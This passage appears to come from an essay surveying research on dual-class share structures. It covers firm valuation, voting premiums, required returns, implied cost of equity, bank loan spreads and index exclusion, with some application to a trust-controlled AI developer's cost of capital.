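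Most researchers compare companies by Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the book value or replacement cost of its assets. A company with $1 billion of assets and a market value of $2 billion has a q of 2. If a similar company under a different kind of controller has a q of 1.8, investors value it 10% lower relative to its assets. The measure is rough because it usually counts debt as well as shares, so a 10% lower q can mean a share price more than 10% lower. A lower q also doesn't show whether investors expect smaller payouts or require a higher return.

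### Votes, equity and value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive data on US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. They found that a company's value rises with its insiders' share of the cash-flow rights and falls with their share of the votes. Their earlier working paper, *Incentives vs. Control* (2004), showed that an extra percentage point of equity raised value most when insiders owned little equity, and an extra point of votes lowered it most when they held few votes. They argued that votes protect managers, who then invest too little, while equity gives managers a reason to pursue growth.

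Companies don't get their share structures at random, so Gompers and colleagues also used instruments. An instrument is a fact about a company that makes two share classes more likely but has no other link to the company's value. If such a fact is associated with a low q, the share structure is the likely cause. They used characteristics of the company when it listed, such as whether it bore a person's name and whether it was in the media industry.

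Adams and Ferreira doubt that these facts meet the definition. Gompers and colleagues stopped using the media industry as an instrument after noticing that it was correlated with q. A person's name on the company has a similar problem. It suggests that a founder or family is still involved, and other research links founders and families directly to value. The instruments may also predict share structure too weakly to give reliable results. When they were used, the statistical significance of the harm from insiders' votes almost disappeared, but that of the benefit from insiders' equity mostly remained.

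The equity result also holds, though with weak instruments, among companies whose insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights. Control was secure in all of these companies, and those whose insiders owned more equity tended to be worth more. Adams and Ferreira call this the only finding that holds under every method in the paper. It suggests that outside shareholders should worry less about how many votes a controller has than about how little the controller loses when the company does badly. A trust with no equity is the extreme case, but the estimate may not apply to it, because insiders with little equity can still enrich themselves and a trust has no owner to enrich.

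### What controllers do with the money

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for the ways controllers use up value at outside shareholders' expense, which a low q doesn't show. They measured separation as the insiders' share of the votes divided by their share of the cash-flow rights. This ratio averaged 2.2 across 503 US companies between 1995 and 2003.

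They started with cash, because managers can misuse it more easily than a factory. If investors trust a company's managers, an unexpected extra dollar in its bank account should raise the value of its shares by about a dollar. In a regression of yearly stock returns on changes in cash, the estimate was

value of an extra dollar = 1.106 − 0.037 × ratio − 0.275 × cash − 0.652 × leverage

The ratio measures separation, cash is the company's existing cash as a fraction of the market value of its low-vote shares, and leverage measures its debt. A further term applies to companies with below-median payouts. At a company with average cash and debt, an extra dollar is worth 83 cents to shareholders if insiders' votes match their equity, and 79 cents if the ratio is at its average of 2.2.

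This effect is small. Cash averaged 32% of the market value of the low-vote shares, so if investors marked down all of an average company's cash by four cents on the dollar, its share price would be about 1.4% lower. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level.

The other three findings support the same conclusion. Where the ratio was higher, chief executives earned more than comparable ones elsewhere, and large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value. Share prices reacted worse when these companies announced acquisitions, and managers were less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked. All four patterns were stronger in companies whose insiders held more than half of the votes.

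According to Adams and Ferreira, the evidence is still mostly correlational, and the ratio of insiders' votes to their equity doesn't separate the effects of the two. Insiders with 80% of the votes and 40% of the equity have the same ratio as insiders with 20% and 10%, so the losses in value might come from too many votes or too little equity. The ratio is undefined for a trust with no equity, because it would mean dividing by zero.

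Among companies where both share classes traded, those with higher voting premiums also had higher excess pay, so the premium seems to contain some information about what controllers take. But three of the four problems involve how a company spends its money, so a trust that insisted on costly safety research could cause similar losses without raising anyone's pay.

### From premium to discount

Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found that dual-class companies listed in the 1990s sold at lower prices relative to earnings from the time they listed, and earned normal returns afterwards. Adams and Ferreira add that 37 of these companies unified their shares within five years, and that their share prices rose 5% to 6% more than expected around the change. Both results suggest that investors had valued the companies less because of their share structure.

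*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) found the opposite at listing. It studied 8,277 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, 695 of them with two share classes. A plain comparison again showed a lower q for the dual-class companies, at listing and in every later year. But the dual-class companies were larger and older than the others and were in different industries.

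Cremers and colleagues looked for a single-class match for each dual-class company. The match had to be in the same industry, have listed within two years of the dual-class company, and have between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. This produced 563 pairs. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, about 14% higher than their matches' average of 2.81.

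After adjustment for other company characteristics, the advantage in q fell from 0.32 at the end of the first year to between 0.10 and 0.20 in years two to four, and to about 0.10 in years five and six. In year seven it became a discount, which eventually settled at 0.23, or about 11% for a company that would otherwise have a q of 2. The timing is less certain than the direction, because the discount appeared only from year nine in two of the three robustness checks.

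Insiders' average share of the equity fell from 44% at listing to 35% four years later, while the wedge grew from 15 points at listing to 23 after eight years. At dual-class companies where the wedge had grown since listing, q fell by about 0.5 more than at single-class companies between the first six years and years seven and eight. Where the wedge had not grown, the extra fall was about 0.2 and statistically insignificant. This fits the earlier finding on insiders' equity, since founders who sell shares but keep their votes lose less money from bad decisions.

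Part of the disagreement with Smart and colleagues probably comes from which companies were listing. Adams and Ferreira point out that many dual-class companies of the 1990s were carve-outs, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary to the public and keeps the votes. Few were the founder-led technology companies that became common later.

### Strong founders get both high prices and extra votes

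If investors are desperate to buy into a newly listing company with a brilliant founder, the founder can demand ten votes a share and still sell stock at a high price, while an ordinary company has to offer equal votes. A researcher who compares the two will find that the company with unequal votes has the higher Tobin's q, even if its share structure adds nothing to its value or reduces it. This selection problem affects nearly every comparison of this kind.

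The premium at listing seems to depend on founders. In the matched sample of Cremers and colleagues, a founder held a top position at 52% of dual-class companies and 40% of the single-class companies matched to them. In the first six years, only dual-class companies whose founder was 49 or younger had a significant valuation advantage over single-class companies without a founder in charge. That advantage was 0.57 in q. In years seven and eight, their relative value was 1.13 lower than in the first six, which would leave a discount of about 0.56. Founders of single-class companies brought no similar premium.

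Cremers and colleagues prefer to explain this as a benefit of protecting young founders while their vision still matters. They accept that companies with high valuations may simply be the ones that choose two share classes, or the ones investors allow to have them. They also mention that investors may get overexcited about a young founder and later calm down.

Some evidence counts against the simplest kind of selection. Sales grew by 41.9% a year at the dual-class companies in the first three years and by 39.9% at their partners, so investors weren't obviously paying for faster growth. Kim and Michaely (2018), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, matched companies on q itself. The dual-class companies still lost more value as they aged. Because both groups started with statistically equivalent values, a high starting value that fades for unrelated reasons can't explain the difference.

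Matching on q doesn't remove every difference, though. Two companies may be worth the same at listing, one because of its founder and the other because of a patent that will last twenty years. The first will lose more value as the founder's ideas run out, whoever has the votes. Family control raises a similar problem. According to Adams and Ferreira, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that founding families held the high-vote class at 89% of the dual-class companies in their sample, and that family control was associated with higher stock returns. This makes the effects of having two share classes hard to separate from those of family control.

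### Companies that change their share structure

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by following the same company before and after it changes its voting rules. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, did this with US data from 1971 to 2022. They examined 186 recapitalizations, in which a company with equal votes adopted two classes, and 224 unifications.

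The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in q at a company that switched with the change over the same years at companies that didn't. If q rises from 1.50 to 1.75 at the first company and from 1.60 to 1.64 at the others, the estimated effect is 0.25 minus 0.04, or 0.21. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the companies. The method works if q would have moved in parallel in both groups without the switch, as it did in the years before.

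The actual estimate for the year of a recapitalization was also 0.21. Most of the gain lasted for five years, but it had nearly disappeared after ten. Citations to the company's later patents, which Kim and colleagues used to measure innovation, rose after the recapitalization and stayed higher. Most of the increase came from companies that began to produce cited patents, rather than from already inventive companies producing more.

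Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which secure control acts as a kind of pay. A founder decides how hard to work on things that are useful only inside the company. Shareholders who can dismiss the founder have a reason to do so once the work is done, because that stops the founder from diverting cash. A founder who foresees this works less. A founder with secure control works harder, but diverts a growing fraction of the cash flow as the years pass. For outside shareholders, the result is

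relative share value = (cash flow with secure control / cash flow without it) × (1 − expected fraction diverted)

Suppose secure control raises a company's cash flow by 10%. When the company is young, investors expect insiders to divert an average of 8% of future cash flow, so its shares are worth about 1% more than those of a single-class company (1.10 × 0.92 ≈ 1.01). Once diversion has reached 12% of cash flow a year, the shares are worth about 3% less (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97).

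In the model, selection could also produce the same rise and fall, but only if the founders who chose two share classes were those who become entrenched slowly, and they would work less hard than other founders. The rise in patent citations after recapitalizations suggests the opposite. Valuations also moved mainly in industries whose workers and equipment are hard to use elsewhere, where founders have the most to lose from dismissal. Among older companies with weak sales, those with two share classes adjusted their investment less to their opportunities, as one would expect of managers protecting what they had built. Young companies showed no such difference.

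This is the best evidence so far that the votes themselves matter, but companies still choose when to recapitalize. A founder with a promising invention may ask for more votes just before investors learn about it, and shareholders may agree for the same reason. Value and patents would then both rise after the change, with nothing unusual beforehand. Kim and colleagues also compared 22 companies that recapitalized on other exchanges in the early 1980s with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which still banned unequal votes. The estimated gain was about 0.28. Although the ban kept the New York companies from switching, the other 22 still chose to do so for reasons it doesn't explain, and the sample is small.

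### What happens to the share price on the day

Share-price reactions to announcements avoid some of the problems with q, because they occur within days and don't depend on how accountants value assets. Kim and colleagues studied 116 recapitalizations and found an abnormal return of 2.9% when a company that had been public for 12 years or less adopted two classes of shares. The return was 3.5 percentage points lower for older companies, making it slightly negative.

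The table lists these results alongside the valuation studies. In Kim and Michaely's draft, young dual-class companies are valued 9% above comparable single-class ones, but their value declines about 10% more as they mature, so older companies of both types are valued about the same.

| Evidence | Young companies | Older companies |
|---|---|---|
| q compared with matched companies (Cremers and colleagues) | +0.32 in first year | −0.23 from year nine |
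| Value compared with single-class companies (Kim and Michaely) | 9% higher | roughly level |
| Share price on adopting two classes (Kim and colleagues) | +2.9% | −0.6% |
| Share price on unifying (Kim and Michaely) | no clear change | +4.4% |

An average over companies of all ages can hide these differences. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka of 142 recapitalizations between 1978 and 1998, in which the average reaction was close to zero. In companies whose insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, profitability and investment rose relative to the industry. With less of their own wealth at stake, these insiders may have been more willing to take risks. This benefit of separation doesn't depend on a visionary founder, and it runs against the finding that value rises with insiders' equity.

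Unifications are harder to interpret. Pajuste (2005) found that company value rose after unifications in continental Europe, and Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of the change. That is a simple before-and-after difference, so a rising stock market could account for some of it. When Kim and colleagues instead compared American companies that unified with ones that kept two classes, they found that q fell at first and recovered later.

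The companies that unify are also unrepresentative. Pajuste found that a wide gap between votes and cash-flow rights makes unification much less likely, and that one motive for unifying was a need to issue new equity. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 18% of the dual-class companies in their sample unified within nine years of listing. Controllers who take the most from outside shareholders probably keep their votes, so the gains at companies that did unify may understate what shareholders elsewhere would gain from unification.

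Merging a company's share classes into one doesn't always end the insiders' control. Lauterbach and Yafeh (2009), in *Long Term Changes in Voting Power and Control Structure*, followed 80 Israeli companies that unified their shares in the 1990s. The controlling shareholders offset their loss of votes, partly by buying more shares beforehand. We can learn little about the cost of control from a share price that barely moves after such a change, because the same person is still in charge.

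### When the rules change for everyone

A change in the law affects even companies that would never have changed their own voting rules. In Belgium, an unusually large example, dual-class companies made up half of the stock exchange's value in 1930, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Shortly before the ban, the exchange had tried to shame these companies by printing asterisks next to their names, one for companies founded with two share classes and two for those that had adopted them later, mostly after listing.

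A 2025 study by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof, described by Adams and Ferreira, found that share prices of the companies with two asterisks fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when parliament abolished the two-class structure. At companies that had started with two classes, however, the asterisks had no effect and the abolition lowered prices slightly. Investors in those companies had known the terms when they bought, whereas investors in the others had often seen insiders change the terms afterwards and seem to have expected worse treatment.

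The pattern looks a lot like the American one, but Belgian companies with one asterisk weren't necessarily young, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. All the companies also reacted on the same few days, so unrelated news could have moved many of them together. Moortgat and colleagues did not allow for this, which makes the results less certain than they look.

In *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) studied how the whole stock market reacted to several regulatory events. Risk-adjusted returns rose when an event made dual-class shares less likely and fell when one made them more likely. Because regulators made the decisions, the method avoids the problem that strong founders choose their own voting rules. It also covers companies with equal votes, whose shareholders may have feared that insiders would later take extra votes for themselves.

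On average, investors seem to prefer that companies not have the option. But the reaction varied across companies, and Lel and colleagues conclude that investors favor two classes at research-intensive, well-governed ones. They argue that a complete ban would reduce research, company value and profits. Their method can't fully exclude the effects of other news because it relies on the whole market's movements on a handful of dates, so I would put more weight on the differences between companies than on the market-wide average.

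### An inconclusive record

Adams and Ferreira found this literature inconclusive in their earlier survey and again in their 2026 one. Few studies deal convincingly with the fact that companies choose their own share structures, and results often depend on how researchers measure the separation of control from cash-flow rights. The mix of companies has also changed. Family and media businesses dominated the American dual-class companies of 1995 to 2002, but founder-led technology companies dominate the recent listings.

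Studies differ even on whether dual-class companies have a higher or lower average q than single-class companies. Cremers and colleagues found a lower average before matching, while Kim and colleagues, who covered a longer period and included older companies, found an average 0.28 higher than at single-class companies. This research does not provide a single percentage that analysts can apply to a new company.

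Conclusions have also shifted within one research project. In 2018 Kim and Michaely reported that innovation slowed more at mature dual-class companies than at others, and they recommended sunset provisions, charter clauses that end unequal votes after a set time or event. The 2026 paper that replaced theirs finds that innovation rises faster at dual-class companies after listing, and warns that sunsets weaken a founder's incentives. Better data may partly explain the change, since the newer paper adds patents that a standard database leaves out for many dual-class companies, but a finding that can reverse when the data improve is not a firm basis for policy.

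"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the average effect, but the evidence that the effect varies with company age is stronger. The age pattern appears in matched pairs, in companies that switched and in announcement returns, and selection would have to take a rather particular form to produce all three. Adams and Ferreira discuss the 2019 version of Kim and Michaely's paper, not the 2026 version, which includes comparisons before and after a switch. I think it more likely than not that secure control costs outside shareholders more as a company gets older, but how much more is still a guess.

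If a trust holds the extra votes, it is uncertain whether the company would initially trade at a premium or a discount. The early premium seems to come from protecting a founder with valuable ideas, and a trust that can dismiss the founder removes some of that protection. The later discount seems to come partly from insiders who sell their equity but keep their votes, and a trust without equity is in a similar position from the start.

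### Cheap votes at a marked-down company

The voting premium also rises as companies age. Adams and Ferreira cite the 2019 version of Kim and Michaely's paper, which found a difference of about 3.8 percentage points between mature and young dual-class companies, up from 3.3 in the 2018 draft. In the 2026 version, premiums were 9.6 points higher in the oldest quarter of companies than in the youngest quarter, after controlling for permanent differences between companies, which is a large gap compared with the average premium of 5.1%. So as these companies age, their votes become more expensive while the companies lose value relative to others. Both changes could happen because controllers take more for themselves.

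Adams and Ferreira offer another explanation. As insiders sell shares, votes may become more likely to affect a decision, which would raise the price of a vote even if controllers took no more than before. Even if the premium and the discount tend to rise together, the premium may not reveal the size of the discount.

High-vote shares can trade at a premium even when the controller makes the company worth more. Suppose a young company's low-vote shares would be worth $50 under ordinary control but trade at $60 because investors admire the founder. The high-vote shares trade at $66 because a bidder might one day pay extra for them. The voting premium is 10%, but there is no control discount, and outside shareholders are 20% better off than they would be under ordinary control.

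A company's charter can produce the opposite combination, a tiny premium and a large discount. *How Dual-Class Share Structures Create Agency Costs* describes two clauses common in recent technology listings. One converts high-vote shares into low-vote shares when their original holder sells them. The other requires anyone who buys the company to pay all shareholders the same price. An investor who buys a high-vote share therefore gets no extra votes and no extra payment in a takeover, and has no reason to pay more for it.

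Suppose a founder owns a tenth of a company's shares but controls it through extra votes. The company's shares are worth $2 billion in total under the founder and would be worth $2.4 billion under a better owner. The founder also gets private benefits worth $100 million, so he or she would need at least $300 million to give up control, $200 million for the shares and $100 million for the lost benefits. If every shareholder must get the same price, the buyer would have to pay $3 billion for the whole company, far more than the $2.4 billion it would then be worth. The founder therefore keeps control, and the company is worth 17% less than it could be, with a voting premium of zero.

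Without the equal-price clause, the buyer could pay the founder $300 million, pay the other shareholders the $1.8 billion their shares are worth now, and still have $300 million left to share with those shareholders. The clause protects small shareholders from being offered less than the founder, but it can also deter buyers from bidding.

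## Returns and borrowing costs when control is separated from ownership

A share price can be low because investors expect a controller to reduce their payouts, or because they require a higher return for holding the shares. Valuations alone can't distinguish these explanations, but later returns can help. Over enough years, a higher cost of equity should produce higher average returns, while diversion that investors correctly foresaw should not affect returns, because they paid less for the shares at the start.

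Detecting a small difference in returns can take many decades of data. Suppose that chance alone typically makes returns on controlled companies differ from those on other companies by 5 percentage points a year, in either direction. An average over 17 years then has a standard error of 1.2 points, so researchers can just about detect an extra return of 2.5 points. Detecting an extra return of 1 point equally reliably would take about a century of data. Smart and colleagues found normal returns after the discounted listings of the 1990s, and Adams and Ferreira report that Gompers and colleagues found no reliable abnormal returns at dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. Neither result rules out a cost of equity one point higher.

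### The control risk premium

Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Control risk premium*, did find extra returns. They studied industrial companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest listed US companies, from 2001 to 2017. Holders of low-vote shares earned about 250 basis points a year more than holders of single-class companies without a controlling family. (A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.)

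The table shows the extra return in basis points a year, taken from *Family Governance is Not the Problem* (Reeb 2026), a set of slides by one of the paper's authors. The columns show returns adjusted for those of the company's industry, the whole market, or companies with similar size and book value relative to price. An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates.

| Type of company | Share of sample | Industry | Market | Size and book value |
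|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dual-class | 9.3% | 250* | 230* | 220* |
| Dual-class, family | 8.3% | 340* | 320* | 250* |
| Dual-class, no family | 1.0% | 80 | 60 | 300 |
| Single-class, family | 24.9% | 190* | 170* | 110 |

Families controlled 89% of the dual-class companies and held, on average, 58% of the votes and 30% of the cash-flow rights. Single-class family companies also earned extra returns, so Anderson and colleagues conclude that investors care more about whether a company has a controlling shareholder than about its voting structure. In *The Wrong Comparison*, a post for the governance research network ECGI, Reeb adds that dual-class family companies did not earn significantly more than single-class ones.

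Those two groups still differ by about 150 basis points in the table, which would be expensive if the difference were real. The evidence from companies without a controlling family is even weaker. One of the three estimates for dual-class companies in this group is higher than the matching estimate for family companies, so the data don't rule out a premium there, but nobody can measure it reliably.

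*The Control Risk Premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft, describes this small group, which supplied only 263 of the draft's 24,724 yearly observations. In more than a third of those observations, a founding family no longer held its stake but the two share classes remained, as at Hershey, whose childless founder gave his ownership to a school trust that has 76% of the votes. Most of the others came from unusual corporate transactions. A trust-controlled AI developer would belong in this group, but the group is too small and too mixed to show what return the developer's investors would require.

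The draft also found that returns rose with the wedge between control and cash-flow rights, but the relationship was no longer significant once the regression included the family's equity stake. Returns were higher where families owned more of the company, which is not what one would expect if investors mainly feared controllers who owned little equity.

### Risks that investors can spread

Uncertainty about a controller doesn't by itself raise the required return. Suppose each of 100 companies has a controller who is equally likely to divert nothing, leaving $5 a share, or to divert $2, leaving $3. Owning one share is risky, but if the controllers act independently, an investor with a share in every company will receive an average of about $4, usually within 10 cents. Investors who can diversify this way will pay $40 a share, instead of the $50 they would pay if they expected no diversion.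 They will still require only a 10% return, because others would outbid anyone who demanded more.

Spreading money across companies doesn't protect shareholders when payouts fall at all of them together. Suppose that, without diversion, each company pays $6 a share when the economy is strong and $4 when it is weak, and that both are equally likely. The table shows what shareholders get under different patterns of diversion, each averaging $1 a share.

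| What the controller takes | Strong economy | Weak economy | Average | Swing around the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.00 | $4.00 | $5 | 20% |
| A fifth of the payout | $4.80 | $3.20 | $4 | 20% |
| $1 every year | $5.00 | $3.00 | $4 | 25% |
| 50 cents in strong years, $1.50 in weak ones | $5.50 | $2.50 | $4 | 37.5% |

A controller who takes a constant fraction of the firm's cash flow lowers the share price but does not change the required return. Taking a fixed amount makes the shares riskier, much as fixed interest payments do, and taking more in recessions makes them riskier still.

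Money that a trust spends on its mission works the same way. A safety budget that shrinks along with a company's revenue mostly lowers the share price. A fixed budget would also raise the cost of equity. If the trust holds back one product for reasons particular to that company, investors can spread the risk by owning other companies, but the loss still lowers the share price.

### Pay for risk or a pleasant surprise

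Anderson and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for risk that investors can't diversify away. Reeb reports that family companies underperformed by 280 to 440 basis points when sales, employment or profits fell in their industries, and that their share prices tended to move together. Reeb's explanation is that families can make credible promises to employees and suppliers because their own wealth and reputation are tied to the company. A family that kept such promises through a slump would leave less for outside shareholders.

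Investors can avoid much of the risk from one industry's slump by owning shares in others, so evidence about the whole economy is more useful. In the 2018 draft, the extra return was especially large when economic uncertainty was high and on days with major economic announcements, as one would expect if it compensated investors for economy-wide risk.

Reeb also shows that standard models of risk leave much of the return unexplained. A portfolio of family companies earned 3.0 to 5.5 percentage points a year more than the models predicted when every period is weighted equally. That makes the result more robust, but it doesn't support the risk explanation in particular, because the unexplained return reflects either a risk that the models miss or companies that did better than investors expected.

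Adams and Ferreira think it is hard to tell whether risk or founders' skill explains the higher returns. Investors may have required an ordinary return and received a higher one because founders ran their companies better than expected. The surprise would have to be large, because an extra 2.5 percentage points a year for 17 years leaves an investor with 52% more money.

Some details in the 2018 draft count against the idea that brilliant founders explain the extra returns. Dual-class companies run by founders earned an extra 280 basis points, while those run by descendants or outside managers earned more than 400, although the differences between these groups were not significant. The sample also started with companies in the index at the end of 2001, so it left out Google and Facebook. Family companies could still have surprised investors in some other way.

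In *The Control Risk Premium*, a critique of the draft, Pajuste (2018) asks what the risk is. The draft had found no excessive pay or lavish spending on headquarters at dual-class family companies, and no separate effect of the wedge. The extra returns appeared only where the high-vote shares didn't trade, and Pajuste sees no clear reason why that should make low-vote shares riskier. Pajuste suggests that investors might simply be prejudiced against dual-class shares and pay too little for them.

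Ownership data provide some evidence against investor prejudice toward dual-class family companies. According to Reeb, institutions held 3.9 percentage points more of the freely traded shares at these companies than at single-class nonfamily ones. But the draft had put the difference at 27 points, and Pajuste objected that the way the draft measured institutional ownership automatically produced higher figures for dual-class family companies. In *The Wrong Comparison*, Reeb accepts that the results don't rule out mispricing.

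Risk and prejudice both make it more expensive for a company to raise equity, because investors pay less for the same expected payouts. If investors required 10% but earned 12.5% because the business did better than they expected, the company's cost of equity was still 10%. Some of the 250 basis points probably came from surprises of this kind, but nobody knows how much.

### Returns after technology listings

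Surprises are easier to see among technology companies. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) followed companies that listed in the US from 1980 to 2024 for up to three years after their first day of trading. The last column compares each company with an established one of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to price.

| Type of listing | Number | Average return | Compared with similar companies |
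|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The three-year technology returns are equivalent to about 12.6% a year for dual-class companies and 6.2% for single-class ones. The gap probably arose because some of the dual-class companies did far better than buyers expected, and a few very large gains can raise an average a great deal. Investors are unlikely to have required twice the return to hold shares with fewer votes. Outside technology, where there were twice as many dual-class listings, returns for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points after adjusting for the returns of similar companies.

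Nearly half of the dual-class technology listings date from 2015 or later, including 56 from 2021 alone, so their returns depend heavily on one period in the stock market. Ritter's figures show that buyers of these shares have done well on average, but not what return such buyers will require in future. A company would be mistaken to assume that its cost of equity is high because earlier investors did well.

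On the first day of trading, share prices rose by an average of 33.1% at dual-class technology companies and 31.0% at single-class ones. Dual-class companies therefore didn't have to offer initial buyers a much bigger discount to the price at which the shares then traded than single-class companies did.

### Working backwards from analysts' forecasts

Researchers can avoid the problem of surprises by using forecasts instead of later returns. The implied cost of equity is the discount rate at which analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings are worth exactly its current share price. A simple version starts from

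price = dividend / (r − g)

where the dividend is next year's, r is the cost of equity and g is the dividend's yearly growth rate. Rearranged, this gives

r = dividend / price + g

If analysts expect a $4 dividend that grows by 6% a year, a share price of $100 implies a cost of equity of 10%, and a price of $80 implies 11%.

Guedhami and Mishra (2009), in *Excess Control, Corporate Governance and Implied Cost of Equity*, applied more elaborate versions of this method to 1,207 companies in Asia and Western Europe. The implied cost of equity was higher where the largest owner had a wider wedge. In a draft with a slightly different sample, Guedhami and Mishra (2007) estimated the effect of a wedge one standard deviation wider at 22 basis points. The average cost of equity in the draft was 12.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the wedge explains very little of the variation between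 companies.

The effect could be larger at a typical American dual-class company. Only 36% of the companies in the draft had any wedge, and the average wedge was about 4 percentage points, compared with 20 or more in the American data. But later research on 21 countries found that strong legal institutions reduce the wedge's effect on the implied cost of equity, which should help American companies.

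The method can also overstate the required return when investors expect lower payouts than analysts forecast. Suppose analysts forecast a $4 dividend, but investors expect only $3.80 because they think the controller will divert 5% of it. If they require a 10% return and expect 6% growth, they will pay $95. A researcher who combines that price with the $4 forecast gets an implied cost of equity of 10.21%. This is 21 basis points above the return investors actually require, a gap close to the estimated effect of the wedge.

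Guedhami and Mishra recognize part of this problem. They argue that investors who think analysts have not allowed enough for a controller's behavior may use a higher discount rate to compensate. Their estimate of the cost of equity therefore includes corrections for overoptimistic forecasts. Those corrections belong with expected payouts under the definition used here, so the true effect on the required return could be well below 22 basis points, or zero.

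### What banks charge

Banks specify the interest rate they want in writing, so loan data avoid some of these difficulties. In *Ownership Structure and the Cost of Corporate Borrowing*, Lin, Ma and colleagues studied 13,331 loans to 3,468 companies in 22 East Asian and Western European countries between 1996 and 2008. They measured each loan's spread, which is the interest charged above a benchmark rate, plus fees. A one-standard-deviation increase in the wedge between control and cash-flow rights raised the average spread by 27 to 38 basis points, or 14% to 19%.

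Lenders worry that a controller will move assets to another company they own, or take large risks, keeping most of the gains and leaving the losses to the bank. The wedge between control and ownership raised borrowing costs more when the chief executive belonged to the controlling family, few analysts followed the company or the loan was long-term. Collateral, loan conditions and strong legal protection for creditors and shareholders reduced the effect.

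The effect was also larger during banking crises. Lin and colleagues cite similar evidence from Lemmon and Lins (2003), who found that in the East Asian crisis, companies whose control and cash-flow rights were separated had stock returns 10% to 20% lower than those of other companies. This supports the idea that controllers cost outside investors more in bad times, when diversification helps least.

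Lenders may charge a higher loan spread to cover higher expected losses, even if they don't require a higher return. If a borrower has a 1% chance of default each year and the bank would lose 60% of its money in a default, the bank needs a spread of about 60 basis points to cover expected losses. If a wider wedge raises the chance of default to 1.5%, the bank needs about 90. This increase of 30 basis points would leave the bank's expected return unchanged, and it falls within the range that Lin and colleagues found.

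Causation is somewhat clearer here than in most of the research on valuations. Lin and colleagues found that a company's spreads also changed when its ownership changed, which rules out explanations based on the company's permanent characteristics. In their study, each one-standard-deviation increase in the main owner's equity stake lowered spreads by 17 to 21 basis points.

A trust without equity can't offer lenders that reassurance, but it usually has no other companies to move the assets to. If its mission makes it cautious, it may also take fewer of the gambles that lenders fear. The main danger for a bank is that the trust could give up so much revenue that the company struggles to repay. Banks can protect themselves with collateral and conditions that ordinary shareholders don't get.

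### Exclusion from the S&P 500

Shares can also become more expensive to issue because some investors can't buy them. In 2017, after the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies with multiple share classes to the S&P 500 and related indices, though existing members could stay. According to Simpson Thacher's *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility for Multiple Share Class* (2023), the rule even excluded some companies whose investors had equal votes, because they had a tax-related structure that uses more than one class.

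Funds that copy an index buy whatever is in it, so excluding a company's shares from the index removes a large group of potential buyers. Other investors then have to hold more of the shares and may want a lower price. This can raise the company's cost of equity even if the controller takes no private benefits.

Founders do not seem to have minded exclusion much. In Ritter's counts, the dual-class share of technology listings fell from 43% in 2017 to 36% in 2018 and 35% in 2019, a dip that involved only a few companies, then rose to 41% in 2020 and 46% in 2021. Either exclusion did founders little harm, perhaps because many new companies would not have met the other entry requirements for years, or founders valued control more than inclusion.

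S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) made all companies with multiple share classes eligible for its indexes again from April 17, 2023, provided they meet the other criteria. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, said it was "surprised and disappointed", according to Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes*. By 2025, 15 of 31 technology listings were dual-class, a slightly larger share than in 2021. These counts show how companies responded but don't measure how much exclusion lowered their share prices.

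Rules meant to protect shareholders could also make founders less willing to raise money. In their 2007 survey, Adams and Ferreira point out that some family companies might avoid public stock markets if they couldn't separate votes from cash-flow rights. If that separation were banned, the cost of capital would seem higher to those families.

### From a higher return to a lower price

Small changes in the required return can have large effects on the share price, especially at a company whose payouts are expected to grow. With a required return of 10% and dividend growth of 6%, the dividend formula gives a price equal to next year's dividend divided by 4%. If investors require another 2.5 points, the divisor rises to 6.5% and the price falls by 38%.

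The table shows the effect of other increases. The last column is for a company that grows at 6% and would be worth $1 trillion at a required return of 10%. It shows how much of the enlarged company must be sold to raise $80 billion.

| Added to a 10% required return | Price cut with no growth | Price cut with 6% growth | Share sold to raise $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 7.4% |
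| 0.22 points | 2% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 points | 7% | 15% | 8.6% |
| 1.0 points | 9% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 points | 20% | 38% | 11.5% |

Reeb puts the usual valuation discount on dual-class companies at 15% to 20%. At 6% growth, raising the required return by only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points would produce that discount, even if controllers diverted nothing. A permanent increase of 2.5 points would produce a much larger discount, unless these companies also paid out at least 30% more than others.

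Slower growth could reconcile the two figures, since a required return 2.5 points higher lowers the price by exactly 20% when dividends don't grow. The dual-class companies in the 2018 draft were on average more than 50 years old, so many may have had modest prospects. Alternatively, part of the 250 basis points may have come from luck. The required return might then be only one point higher instead of 2.5, which would still lower a growing company's price by 20% but would be too small a difference to detect reliably in 17 years of returns.

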